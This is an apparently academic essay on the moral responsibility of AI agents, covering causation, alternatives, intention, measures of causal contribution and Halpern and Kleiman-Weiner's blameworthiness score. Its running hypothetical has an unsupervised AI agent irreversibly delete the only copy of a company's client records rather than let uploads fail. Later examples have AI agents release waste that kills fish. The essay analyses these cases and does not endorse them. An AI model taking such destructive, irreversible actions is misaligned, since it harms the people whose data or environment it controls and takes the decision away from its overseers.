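# Causation, Alternatives and Intention as Grounds for the Responsibility of AI Agents

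## Responsibility, its three grounds, and what it means for them to have degrees

An agent is morally responsible for an outcome when it is related to that outcome in a way that makes blame or praise fitting. Most people explain a person's responsibility by some mix of three grounds: the person caused the outcome, could have done something else, and intended the outcome or at least foresaw it. AI agents, programs that choose their own steps towards a goal with little supervision, now cause outcomes for which people want to blame someone, often after a designer or another system has limited what the agents can do.

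Suppose a company uses an AI agent to keep its file server below a storage limit. At first the agent could ask an employee whenever it was unsure about a file, but employees found the questions tiresome, so the developer removed the function. One night the server fills up, and the agent can either delete a folder of old client records or let the next morning's uploads fail. It deletes the folder, which held the only copy. An employee would have said no if asked. Is the agent less responsible for the loss because the developer removed its option to ask? If so, whom is it less responsible than, and by how much?

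### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsibility" covers several relations, and an agent can easily be causally responsible for an outcome without being morally responsible for it. Suppose someone flips a switch and causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* notes that this may cast doubt on the person's blameworthiness but does not change their causal contribution. Similarly, a small child can cause damage without being the kind of agent that bears moral responsibility for anything.

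Blameworthiness, the degree of blame an agent deserves for a bad outcome, is narrower than moral responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish being the author of an outcome from being open to blame for it. An agent who is the author of a harm owes an explanation, but no blame follows if the explanation is good enough.

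Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it can exist without moral blame. As Porter and colleagues note, some regulatory offences require no guilty state of mind, and an employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong. A court could make the company in the example pay its clients for the lost records without deciding whether anyone there deserved blame.

### The three grounds, and knowledge

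Causation matters because agents are usually responsible for an outcome through their responsibility for an act that caused it. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the principle that if an agent is responsible for X, and X causes Y, then the agent is also responsible for Y, provided that the agent meets the relevant conditions on knowledge. Causing a harm is not enough by itself to make an agent responsible for it, as the switch shows.

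Of the three grounds for responsibility, restrictions most directly affect the ability to do otherwise. In *Responsibility of AI Systems*, Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) adopt three conditions from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees: the agent is autonomous, acts intentionally and can tell right from wrong; its action is causally related to the outcome; and it had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The word "reasonable" matters because an agent may have an option that nobody could fairly expect it to take.

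Intention here means acting in order to bring the outcome about, whether as a goal or as a means to one. People resent an injury done out of malice far more than the same injury done by accident. Causation is often taken to be a strict requirement for responsibility, but intention is not strictly required, since a careless driver who intends no harm can still deserve blame for a death. Foresight is related to intention but weaker, and it leads to the condition on knowledge.

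In the standard example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and Mary falls and breaks an arm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John might need to be aware of four things to be blameworthy: what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and that he has an alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But if he made that mistake because he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would say that the excuse fails, at least in part. They disagree about whether he must have foreseen the harm or whether it is enough that he reasonably could have. They also disagree about awareness of alternatives. Neil Levy holds that blame requires a belief that alternatives are available, while Sartorio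 argues that someone can be blameworthy even knowing that there were none, so long as that knowledge played no part in the decision. Most philosophers treat knowledge as separate from control over one's action, though the *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* mention some who treat it as a component of control and a few who deny that it is a distinct condition at all.

The distinction is hard to maintain in the office case because the option the developer removed was a way of getting information. Dastani and Yazdanpanah discuss a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian while turning because a building hid the pedestrian from it. The car's ignorance may not excuse it if it could have got the information from another car or from a camera on the building. The office agent once had such a source. Removing it limited both what the agent could do and what it could know, so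 the one restriction weakens two conditions.

### Thresholds and scales

Calling the agent "less responsible" assumes that responsibility comes in degrees, but some of its grounds may not. A condition can be a threshold, which an agent either meets or fails to meet, or a scale, which agents can meet to different degrees. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a threshold. On the test they adopt, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The deletion command passes this test, and the developer's update very plausibly does too, since without it the agent would have asked first. The test gives no way to rank the two.

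Blame seems to come in degrees. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and fail to come. Marcia has been depressed and could hardly get off the couch, while Thomas was watching a film he liked. Marcia still meets the threshold for responsibility because her reasoning could respond to reasons. She would have left the apartment if someone had offered her a million dollars or if it had caught fire. Yet Thomas deserves more blame. Coates and Swenson argue that the degree of responsibility depends partly on how much circumstances would have to change before the agent, given sufficient reason to act differently, did so. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory they build on, say that responsibility itself is only a threshold and that blameworthiness alone has degrees. For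 the office agent, the disagreement is partly about wording, since it could deserve less blame on either view.

Something that comes in degrees can also have a threshold. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held that a person under threat acts more or less voluntarily, but that their consent is either valid or not. The course handout *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026) reports his view that the point at which a lack of voluntariness makes consent invalid is a matter of policy and can vary with the purpose. The same consent may be good enough to defeat a criminal charge but too weak to make a contract binding.

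Even where there is a scale, it may only give an ordering. The Mohs scale rates the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10, but the numbers only show which mineral is harder; a mineral at 8 is not twice as hard as one at 4. On the Celsius scale, the differences between temperatures are also meaningful, but 60 degrees is still not twice as hot as 30. (Both examples are in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*.) An ordering is enough to say that the office agent is less blameworthy than a clerk who had a telephone and did not use it. Saying that the agent is half as blameworthy requires a true zero and meaningful ratios. So does the proportionality principle, the claim that, other things equal, responsibility rises in proportion to causal contribution. The ordering may also be incomplete, since it is not obvious how to rank an agent with few options and a bad aim against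 one with many options that was merely careless.

The usual argument for degrees of responsibility does not show that those degrees can be expressed as numbers. Placani and Broadhead (2021), in *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*, point out that "more blameworthy" can mean deserving a larger amount of blame, being more deserving of blame, or both. They defend talk of degrees on grounds of fairness, though they do not offer this as a full argument. If one agent intends a harm and another could not have foreseen it, treating them alike would be unfair. This supports treating different cases differently, and an ordering is enough for that.

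An excuse blocks all blame for a wrong act, while mitigation only reduces blame or punishment. Kiener allows for both in *Coercion* when he writes that people forced into damaging property are normally not blameworthy, "or at least less so". If the ability to do otherwise is purely a threshold, a restriction may or may not excuse the office agent, but it cannot mitigate through that ground. If the ability has degrees, a restriction can either excuse or mitigate.

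### A small causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others. It can be used to work out what would have happened if things had been different. The office case needs only two variables. A is 1 if the agent deletes the folder and 0 if it leaves it alone, and R is 1 if the records are lost and 0 if they survive. The equation is R = A. Factors outside the model lead the agent to delete the folder, which sets A to 1, so R is also 1.

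To find out what would have happened if the agent had held back, we set A to 0 by hand, ignoring whatever normally fixes A, and leave the equation for R as it is. This gives R = 0, so the deletion made the difference. The equation runs in only one direction. Setting R to 0 by hand, as if a technician had recovered the files, leaves A at 1, because recovering the files does not undo the agent's choice.

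*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) extends models of this kind with probabilities, for what the agent thinks may happen, and utilities, for what it prefers. The results depend on which variables the modeller includes, and the two-variable version leaves out the option of asking, which is the point at issue. Adding that option gives A a third value, "ask first", for which R is 0.

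### Four kinds of restriction

An agent's option set is the set of actions it can take in a given situation. A restriction is anything a designer or another system does that removes an option, penalizes it, makes the agent unlikely to take it, or makes it ineffective. Each of these four kinds of restriction changes a different part of the model.

| Restriction | In the office | What changes in the model |
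|---|---|---|
| Option removed | The developer deletes the function for asking | A loses the value "ask first" |
| Option made costly | Every question lowers the agent's performance score | The utility of asking falls |
| Disposition trained in | The function works, but training rewarded finishing without interruptions, and the agent almost never asks | Whatever fixes the value of A |
| Option made ineffective | The agent asks, a mail filter discards the question, and the deletion goes ahead when no reply comes | The equation for R: asking no longer saves the records |

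Removal and cost have close human parallels. Feinberg calls it compulsion when an alternative is made impossible, as with a locked door. Coercion leaves the alternative available but makes its consequences too bad to accept, as when a gunman demands your money or your life. The victim of coercion still chooses, and so can in principle be responsible for the choice, though the pressure may excuse it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat cost similarly. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, then Tom's death depended entirely on Bob's doing nothing, but people would still not usually blame Bob.

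Dastani and Yazdanpanah vary their driving case in the same way. If the brakes have failed and there are barriers on both sides of the road, they think holding the driving software responsible is unjustified. If swerving is possible but illegal, with a severe fine for the owner or the manufacturer, they leave open whether holding it responsible is justified. They also leave this open when the manufacturer has designed the car to rank its passengers' safety above everything else, so that the car never treats swerving into a roadblock as an option.

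The last case is hard, and it is probably the most common one for AI agents. A person under threat has wants of their own that the threat overrides. With a trained disposition, there may be no separate wants to override, since the developer has shaped the wants themselves. Timing also matters. A penalty for asking that applies while the agent is at work makes asking a worse option, but the same penalty applied during training has already become a disposition by the time the agent starts work.

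A backup mechanism is a device that would force an outcome if the agent chose differently, but that never has to act. Suppose a script would have deleted the folder at six in the morning if it was still there, but the agent deletes it at two, so the script does nothing. We can add the script to the model as a variable B, with B = 1 − A, and let R be 1 if either A or B is 1. If we then set A to 0 by hand, B becomes 1 and the records are still lost. By the simple test, the agent's deletion made no difference, even though the agent deleted the records.

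Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use an example with the same structure, in which Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw if she does not. Their definition of causation, which Halpern developed earlier with Judea Pearl, allows us to keep Billy's rock in his hand, where it actually stayed, when we ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown. The bottle then survives, so her throw counts as a cause. In the office example, holding B at 0 likewise makes the agent's action count as a cause.

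A backup mechanism and the fourth restriction both make a different choice futile, but they differ in what actually happened. The mail filter discarded a real message, and the agent went ahead because it got no answer. The script played no part in events, and it could not have influenced the decision unless the agent knew about it. A filter that never had a message to discard, and that the agent did not know about, would effectively be a backup mechanism.

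### The agent and its makers

Whether the office agent is responsible, and how far, is a separate question from whether the developer is. (Porter and colleagues, like most of the literature, hold that an AI system cannot be morally responsible at all.) The developer's update was itself an act, with its own effects and alternatives, and with whatever the developer intended or could have foreseen, so all three grounds apply to it too. Both the agent and the developer might deserve a great deal of blame, because there is no fixed amount to divide between them, and blaming the agent less does not necessarily mean blaming the developer more. Neither may meet the conditions for responsibility, if the agent is not the kind of thing that can and the developer could not reasonably have foreseen the loss. Philosophers call a harm for which no one meets the conditions a responsibility gap.

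It helps to specify what each party is supposed to be responsible for. The agent deleted a folder, the developer removed a safeguard, and someone at the company decided to run the agent unsupervised at night with access to the only copy of the records. When people don't make these distinctions, they tend to blame whoever was closest to the harm. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and was the only one held liable. Uber's self-driving unit settled the civil claim out of court, and prosecutors said the corporation was not criminally liable. As a result, earlier failures that contributed to the crash, including weak risk controls in the vehicle and a poor safety culture, received little legal scrutiny.

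## Companies polluting a river: whether causation comes in degrees

In the office case, a single deletion destroyed the records, but most large harms have several contributors. Under the proportionality principle, responsibility rises with causal contribution, other things equal, so applying it requires knowing how much each one contributed.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, approach the question through a river. Companies dump chemicals into it, and a species of fish dies out. In the circumstances, ten units of chemicals are necessary and sufficient to kill the fish. The five cases differ only in who dumps how much:

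- **9 and 1:** company A dumps nine units and company B dumps one.
- **10 alone:** A dumps ten units and there is no other company.
- **5 and 5:** A and B dump five units each.
- **10 and 10:** A and B dump ten units each.
- **10, 10 and 10:** A, B and C dump ten units each.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs stipulate that the companies are alike in everything else relevant to responsibility, such as what they know. They find it plausible that A is more responsible than B in 9 and 1 because A contributes more.

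### Which acts are causes

Under the simplest test, something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. This test works in the 9 and 1 case, where the fish would have lived if either company had held back. It fails in the 10 and 10 case, because either company's chemicals would have killed the fish without the other's. Neither company passes the test, even though together they killed every fish. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the effect.

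Porter and colleagues adopt a test that handles such cases, known to lawyers as the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In the 10 and 10 case, A's dumping and the state of the river formed a sufficient set, which would not have been sufficient without A's dumping. A is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B.

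The test also works when no single act is enough. Suppose three hikers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, and any two of them could have lifted it. No single hiker's effort was necessary or sufficient. But each hiker belongs to two pairs that could have lifted the trunk, and the other member of each pair could not have lifted it alone, so all three hikers are causes of the rescue.

### Putting a number on a contribution

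The necessary-element test gives only a yes or a no. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a numerical measure of an act's contribution, which Halpern (2018) explains with an election in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. The contribution is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act made a difference to the outcome. If Mr B wins by 11 votes to 0, five of his voters would have to switch sides, making it 6 to 5, before each remaining vote for him became decisive. So k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If he wins 6 to 5, every vote for him is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters scores 1. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

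Chockler and Halpern call this number the "degree of responsibility", although it does not depend on what the agent knew or wanted. Their "degree of blame" is the degree of responsibility that the agent should expect to have, given what it knows. Halpern describes a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

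Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees instead take every set of acts that was sufficient for the outcome, count the sets in which a given agent's act was indispensable, and divide that count by the total of the counts for all the agents. The shares always add up to 1.

An example from Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* shows how the count works. Joe needs $800 for his rent. Two friends owe him $300 each, two others owe him $500 each, and none of them pays, so Joe loses his home. A set of failures to pay was sufficient for this if the friends outside the set owed less than $800 in total. Six sets meet this condition: the two $500 friends, any three friends (four sets), and all four friends. Each $500 friend is indispensable to four of these sets and each $300 friend to two, which makes twelve in total, so each $500 friend gets 1/3 and each $300 friend gets 1/6. This fits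 Bernstein's view that the friends with the larger debts are intuitively more responsible. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all four friends 1/2, because for each of them, payment by one other friend could have made their own payment decisive.

The ratio of the shares in this example is two to one, while the ratio of the debts is five to three. They differ because the count measures how much power an act had over the outcome, which need not match the act's size. The count is a standard measure of voting power, the normalized Penrose–Banzhaf index, applied to acts. The index counts how often a voter can turn a winning coalition into a losing one. Here we treat each act as a voter and each sufficient set as a winning coalition.

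Braham and van Hees include sets in which some other member is superfluous, which can change each member's share. Suppose a motion passes if the chair of a committee votes for it or if three of the four other members do, and all five vote for it. If we counted only sets without superfluous members, the chair would belong to one set and each other member to three. The chair, who could have passed the motion alone, would get a share of 1/13, and each other member would get 3/13. On Braham and van Hees's count, the chair gets 11/23 and each other member gets 3/23.

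We can apply the count to the river in two ways. If each company's dumping is one act, then A and B get 1/2 each when A dumps 9 units and B dumps 1, since neither act is sufficient without the other. But Braham and van Hees also allow us to split a large act into small equal ones. If each unit is a separate act, A performs nine of the ten and gets 9/10. When there is only one kind of chemical, a company's share by this second method is its fraction of everything dumped.

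How we divide the acts can even determine who counts as a cause. Suppose A dumps twenty units and B dumps five. If we count by company, B is not a cause at all, because A's dumping was sufficient on its own and adding B's never turns an insufficient set of acts into a sufficient one. If we count by unit, B's share of the causation is 1/5.

Carolina Sartorio distinguishes two things that a measure might capture: how close a cause comes to being necessary for the effect, and how close it comes to being sufficient. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. Oxygen was closer to being necessary, because there could have been no fire without it, whereas a careless smoker might have started one without the lightning. The lightning was closer to being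 sufficient, because it made a fire very likely, whereas forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

Chockler and Halpern's formula measures how close a cause is to being necessary for the effect. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs argue for measuring how close it is to being sufficient, but they give no formula. An obvious one for the river is the amount a company dumped divided by the ten units needed to kill the fish, up to a maximum of 1.

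| Case | Chockler and Halpern, 1/(k+1) | Count of sets, by company | Count of sets, by unit | Closeness to sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 9/10 and 1/10 | 9/10 and 1/10 |
| 10 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| 10 and 10 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| 10, 10 and 10 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1 each |

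The last two columns differ only when there is more poison than it takes to kill the fish, because one method divides by the amount dumped and the other by the amount needed. The measures can differ widely in the elections. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each winning voter 1/6 in the 11–0 election and 1 in the 6–5 election. Counting sets gives 1/11 and 1/6. Closeness to sufficiency gives 1/6 in both, because Mr B needs six votes in either election.

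### Choosing between the measures

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs use the river to argue for two conditions on any measure meant to bear on responsibility. The first is that it should not automatically give all necessary causes the same value. When A releases 9 units of pollutant and the other company releases 1, both are necessary for the damage, but A seems more responsible. A is necessary both when it releases all 10 units and when each company releases 5, but it seems more responsible when it does all the damage itself.

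The second condition is that adding further independent causes should not lower an existing cause's contribution. A does the same thing in the 10 and 10 case as in the 10, 10 and 10 case. If C's arrival made A less responsible, wrongdoers could reduce their responsibility by involving more people. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman mocked this idea: "Just invite a few more friends to participate."

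Closeness to necessity violates both conditions, and closeness to sufficiency meets both. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs suggest that Braham and van Hees's account has much the same problem as Chockler and Halpern's. They are right about the count by company, but the count by unit meets the first condition and violates only the second.

The second condition is more doubtful than the first. Chockler and Halpern started from the intuition that a voter in an 11–0 election is less responsible for the result than a voter in a 6–5 election. Bernstein reports that many people have a similar intuition about a hundred assassins who each press a button that would have killed the victim by itself. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs reply that when a thousand companies dump chemicals, dumping starts to look normal, and it is hard to behave well when nobody else does. Each company may then have a partial excuse, even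 though its causal contribution is no smaller. This is plausible for companies that watch each other but less convincing for assassins who don't know about each other. It also doesn't explain the intuition about voters, whose behaviour is equally normal in both elections.

Their other argument is about what the concept of causation is for. Knowing that A dumped ten units is enough to predict and explain the death of the fish, whether or not C dumped anything. If a cause is just as useful for prediction and explanation when other causes are present, they see no reason to say that it contributed less.

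Closeness to sufficiency is also hard to measure, because nothing is sufficient on its own. Ten units would not have killed the fish if a flood had diluted them or an activist had poured in an antidote, so we have to hold the circumstances fixed. But if we counted B's one unit among the circumstances in 9 and 1, A's nine units would be fully sufficient, and by the same reasoning so would B's one. The measure therefore has to distinguish causes from background conditions. Zimmerman thinks it makes no moral difference whether an act's effect depends on another person's act or on things like the laws of physics. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman replies that when we assign responsibility, we treat a second gunman's shot as a cause and the absence of an obstacle as background. That seems to describe what people do, but it means that the resulting number depends partly on a decision about what to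 hold fixed.

### The case against degrees

Sartorio argues that degrees of causation are an illusion. Suppose you shoot someone and your bullet kills them. In a second case, a bird flies into your bullet and slows it so much that it would not kill on its own, but the bird also knocks a boulder loose, and the bullet and the boulder together kill the victim. You seem to contribute less here than in the first case, because your bullet is no longer sufficient for the death. In a third case, your bullet is one of many that hit the victim at once, each of them enough to kill. You again seem to contribute less than in the first case, because your bullet is no longer necessary.

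Sartorio then compares the bird case with the crowd of shooters. Your bullet is necessary but not sufficient in the bird case, and sufficient but not necessary in the crowd case. She has no clear intuition about which contribution is larger.

Bernstein raises a similar puzzle. Two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same victim. In one version, either bullet alone is enough to kill, and in the other, the victim is unusually hardy and it takes both. Each assassin could be considered more responsible in the first version, because each shot was sufficient, or in the second, because the victim would have lived if either assassin had held back. Bernstein concludes that the proportionality principle is indeterminate, because it can use either notion of causation and no principled rule exists for choosing between them.

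Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs measure causal contribution by closeness to sufficiency, so on their view each assassin contributes more when one bullet is enough. They think the moral question remains hard because an assassin shooting at the hardy victim could have prevented the death by not firing, while an assassin shooting at the ordinary victim could not. The proportionality principle applies only when other things are equal, so it does not settle the comparison.

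They support this by adding a third assassin to the version with the ordinary victim. Each shot is then even further from being necessary, but nobody seems less responsible. They also imagine an assassin who could have stopped the other one from firing. This assassin seems to deserve extra blame, although the shot is no closer to being necessary. Both examples suggest that responsibility depends on whether the agent could have prevented the death. If so, part of the apparent puzzle about causation is about the agent's alternatives.

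In *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, Demirtas (2023) thinks that Sartorio gives up on degrees of causation too early. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, but hardly anyone infers that moral rightness is an illusion. Theories of causation also conflict, for example over whether failing to act can be a cause. Demirtas also doubts that, without degrees of causation, we could make sense of all the questions that seem to involve them. Historians ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism, and courts may need to know how much each of two factories contributed to a river's pollution.

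Baron and colleagues think we can explain differences in responsibility without degrees of causation. In an example from Sartorio, several people each release ten litres of toxic liquid at a lake. All of one person's liquid ends up in the water, while almost all of another's evaporates and only a drop gets in. The first person is more culpable, and Baron and colleagues explain this by saying that this person caused more pollution, without adding that they were "more of a cause" of it. Where the harm has no parts, as with a death, they look for something else that varies, such as how negligent each person was or how hard each one hit the victim. In general, whatever makes one act more of a cause than another can explain the difference in responsibility directly. In 9 and 1, we could say that A is more responsible because it dumped more.

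They acknowledge that this shows only that we can do without degrees of causation. To show that we should, they use the writing of their own paper as an example. Suppose one author had the idea without which there would have been no paper, a second put in the most hours, mainly on references and tidying up, and a third wrote most of the words. Each of these facts matters for something, such as who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions. But they see no sensible way to decide which one measures an author's degree of causation.

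Could we combine the different rankings into a single one? Baron and colleagues argue that we can't, using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about combining voters' preferences. With three or more items to rank, no method can do all of the following:

- handle every possible pattern of rankings
- place x above y whenever all the separate rankings do
- compare x and y without regard to how either of them compares with a third item
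- avoid always copying the same one of the separate rankings

They conclude that any reasonable combination will leave some pairs of causes unranked, and that an incomplete ordering is not enough to allocate responsibility.

This argument is weaker than the one about authorship. Arrow's theorem assumes that we have only rankings. If we could score necessity and sufficiency on a common scale, we could average the scores, although someone would have to choose the weights. The argument may also imply that blameworthiness can't be completely ordered, since it depends on several things too. Baron and colleagues answer that nobody combines moral, legal and other kinds of responsibility into one. But moral blame alone depends on knowledge, intention and more. If its ordering is also incomplete, then incomplete ordering is not a problem specific to causation.

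In *Degrees of Token Causality*, a paper for a 2026 conference, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg argue that causation comes in degrees in single cases, and that this doesn't require a unique measure. Someone with diabetes whose blood glucose was low one morning might list many causes, including the previous day's exercise, an insulin dose and breakfast. To avoid a repeat, they need to know which of these contributed most. Researchers can separately estimate how much exercise or a meal changed the episode's probability, timing and severity, and each estimate is useful even if nobody can say which is the true degree of causation. Illari and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's ratings of causes vary systematically with the structure of the case.

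Their defence does not save the proportionality principle, however, because they agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. The remaining disagreement is fairly small. Both sides accept that there are several quantities, that different ones are useful for different purposes, and that "how much did it contribute?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the quantity.

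### Whether responsibility follows contribution

Demirtas accepts degrees of causation but rejects the proportionality principle. For each of several measures of contribution, he describes wrongdoers who seem equally blameworthy although their contributions differ. If contribution is the energy an agent transfers to the victim, people who smother children contribute less than people who smother healthy adults, and the principle would make them less responsible. If it is the portion of the outcome that depends on the agent, two equal partners in a smear campaign contribute different amounts because slightly more of one partner's material happened to get into the final video. If it is how hard the agent would be to replace, the principle would make a kidnapper of well-guarded people more responsible than a kidnapper of ordinary people.

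One of his examples has the same structure as the 9 and 1 case. Suzy and Billy plan to kill a man and find him standing at the edge of a cliff. Three units of force will send him over. They each push him with their fingertips, Suzy with one unit and Billy with two. It seems wrong to say that Billy deserves twice as much blame, or even noticeably more.

The difference in amounts seems to matter in the river but not on the cliff, probably because Suzy and Billy share a plan to kill, while we naturally imagine the companies as careless. A careless company that dumps nine units runs a larger risk of killing the fish than one that dumps a single unit, so it seems more reckless as well as more of a cause. If the companies had agreed to kill the fish and then divided the barrels nine to one for convenience, the difference in blame would largely disappear. Recklessness therefore explains the difference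 between A and B well enough, though Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs say that only the proportionality principle can explain it. They could reply that we should imagine two equally reckless companies, but then it is no longer obvious that A is more responsible.

Bernstein finds that the leading theories of causation don't supply a suitable quantity either. In one of her examples, two soldiers must each press a button to launch a weapon, and one does so by dancing on it. The dancer transfers more energy but is no more responsible for the launch.

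She also points out that the principle makes responsibility depend on luck. The assassins don't know whether their victim is hardy, so they can't control how much each of them contributes. Likewise, if B's chemicals happened to neutralize half of A's, A's ten units would have the effect of five, and A would be less responsible through no merit of its own. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs accept this consequence and leave open whether it is a problem.

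### Shares of blame and shares of the bill

Kaiserman uses the term "pie fallacy" for the belief that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. In his view, how responsible an agent is depends only on the agent, the outcome and the relations between them. If two assassins each fire a fatal bullet at the same moment, each is as responsible as a lone assassin would be, because each shot fully caused the death.

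Kaiserman does think that an assassin is less responsible when it takes both bullets to kill a hardy victim, since each shot then only contributes to causing the death. But this reduction doesn't depend on the other assassin taking some of the blame. It would be just as large if the second gun had been lying on a shelf and had gone off by accident, leaving nobody else to blame. Braham and van Hees also avoid the fallacy. Their causal shares add up to 1, but they allow that someone with a partial share of the cause may bear full responsibility.

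Compensation is more like a pie, because the victims should normally recover their loss only once. Suppose that in 9 and 1 the death of the fish costs local fishermen $1 million. Under joint and several liability, a common rule for harms that cannot be divided, each wrongdoer owes the victims the whole sum. The fishermen can collect all of it from B, who must then seek A's share from A. If A is bankrupt, B bears the full $1 million despite having contributed only one of the ten units. Under proportionate liability, B owes $100,000, and if A is bankrupt the fishermen lose the other $900,000.

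Kaiserman argues for partial liability, under which a wrongdoer should pay only to the degree that the wrong contributed to the loss. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that the law of civil wrongs exists to make people repair the losses they wrongfully caused. On this view, making B pay for the whole loss would make it repair more than it caused.

There is also a good argument for the other rule, since the fishermen did nothing wrong and would have lost nothing without B's one unit. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on which measure of causation we use. By closeness to necessity, B is a full cause and has little ground to object to paying for the whole loss, while by closeness to sufficiency it is only a tenth of a cause. In 10 and 10, even Kaiserman's principle would seem to make each company liable for the whole loss, since each company's dumping was a full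 cause of it.

### An AI agent among many contributors

Suppose a company lets five AI agents control its waste valves, and each releases two units. Measured by closeness to sufficiency, each agent contributed 1/5. The company's decision to let them discharge ten units in total was enough to kill the fish, so splitting the work among agents does not reduce the company's own contribution. If each agent had released ten units, each would count as a full cause, and the other four agents' releases would not reduce its contribution.

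The pie fallacy is especially tempting when some contributors may be unable to bear blame. Suppose a human operator releases five units and an AI agent that cannot be responsible releases the other five. On Kaiserman's view, the operator does not take over the agent's half of the blame, because blame is not a fixed total to be divided between them. The operator is as responsible as if the other five units had come from a leaking pipe, unless the operator also did something wrong in setting up or supervising the agent.

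Demirtas goes further and holds that nobody is responsible for what an AI system does. He argues that responsibility depends only on factors internal to an agent, and that what an AI system does is at most a consequence of people's actions. This gap in responsibility does not trouble him, because people could still owe compensation when an AI system causes harm. His argument requires that consequences do not affect responsibility at all, which is a much stronger claim than that responsibility is not proportional to contribution.

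A restriction on an AI agent may or may not change its causal contribution. If a designer limits a valve to five units, the agent can't release ten, and its contribution may be smaller. But suppose the designer removes the agent's option of storing the waste in a tank, and the agent releases nine units when it could still have kept the valve shut and stopped production. Those nine units do the same damage as nine units from an agent that had a tank and didn't use it, and all the measures in the table give the two agents the same score. If the agent without a tank deserves less blame, it must be because its alternatives were worse.

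The designer's contribution is harder to measure. The companies polluting the river act side by side and their contributions come in the same units, but a designer acts through the agent, and there is no common unit for removing a tank and opening a valve. Probability might provide one, because developers can often run an AI agent many times in the same situation, with and without an option, and see how often it causes the harm. If the agent released the waste in 60 of 100 runs without the tank and in 5 of 100 with it, the designer would have good evidence that removing the tank made the harm much more likely. The agent would still have kept the valve shut in the other 40 runs without the tank, so keeping it shut was a real option.

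## Two assassins: blame measured against the available alternatives

The measures of causal contribution give the same score to an agent with no storage tank and to one that ignored its tank. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, a number between 0 and 1, can distinguish the two because it compares what an agent did with what else it could have done.

### How the score works

We take each alternative in turn and work out how much less likely the harm would have been if the agent had chosen it. We then multiply this drop in probability by a factor that shrinks as the alternative gets costlier for the agent. The largest product is the degree of blameworthiness. For an action a and an alternative b, the product is:

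(P(harm if a) − P(harm if b)) × (N − extra cost of b) / N

If b would have made the harm more likely, the drop counts as 0. If b would have cost no more than a, the extra cost counts as 0. N is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost matters.

In the office case, suppose that if the agent deletes the folder, the records are permanently lost with probability 0.9, since another copy might exist. Asking first would have reduced this only to 0.3, because a busy employee might say yes without checking, and leaving the folder alone would have reduced it to 0.05. Asking has an extra cost of 1, and leaving the folder alone has an extra cost of 4 because the morning's uploads would fail. Let N be 10.

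| Alternative | Drop in probability | Cost factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 | (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6 | 0.51 |

The agent's degree of blameworthiness is therefore 0.54. Asking determines the score, even though leaving the folder alone would have been safer. Which alternative determines the score depends on N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect to vary with the situation and admit is somewhat subjective. If N were 20, asking would yield 0.57 and leaving the folder alone 0.68. Across all possible values of N, the score for this one deletion ranges from about 0.45 to about 0.85.

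The score is always for a particular outcome, so an available alternative counts towards it only if it would have made that outcome less likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of someone who can pull a lever when six people are about to die. Five will die either way, but pulling the lever cuts the sixth person's chance of dying from 1 to 0.2. Someone who doesn't pull it has a score of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth.

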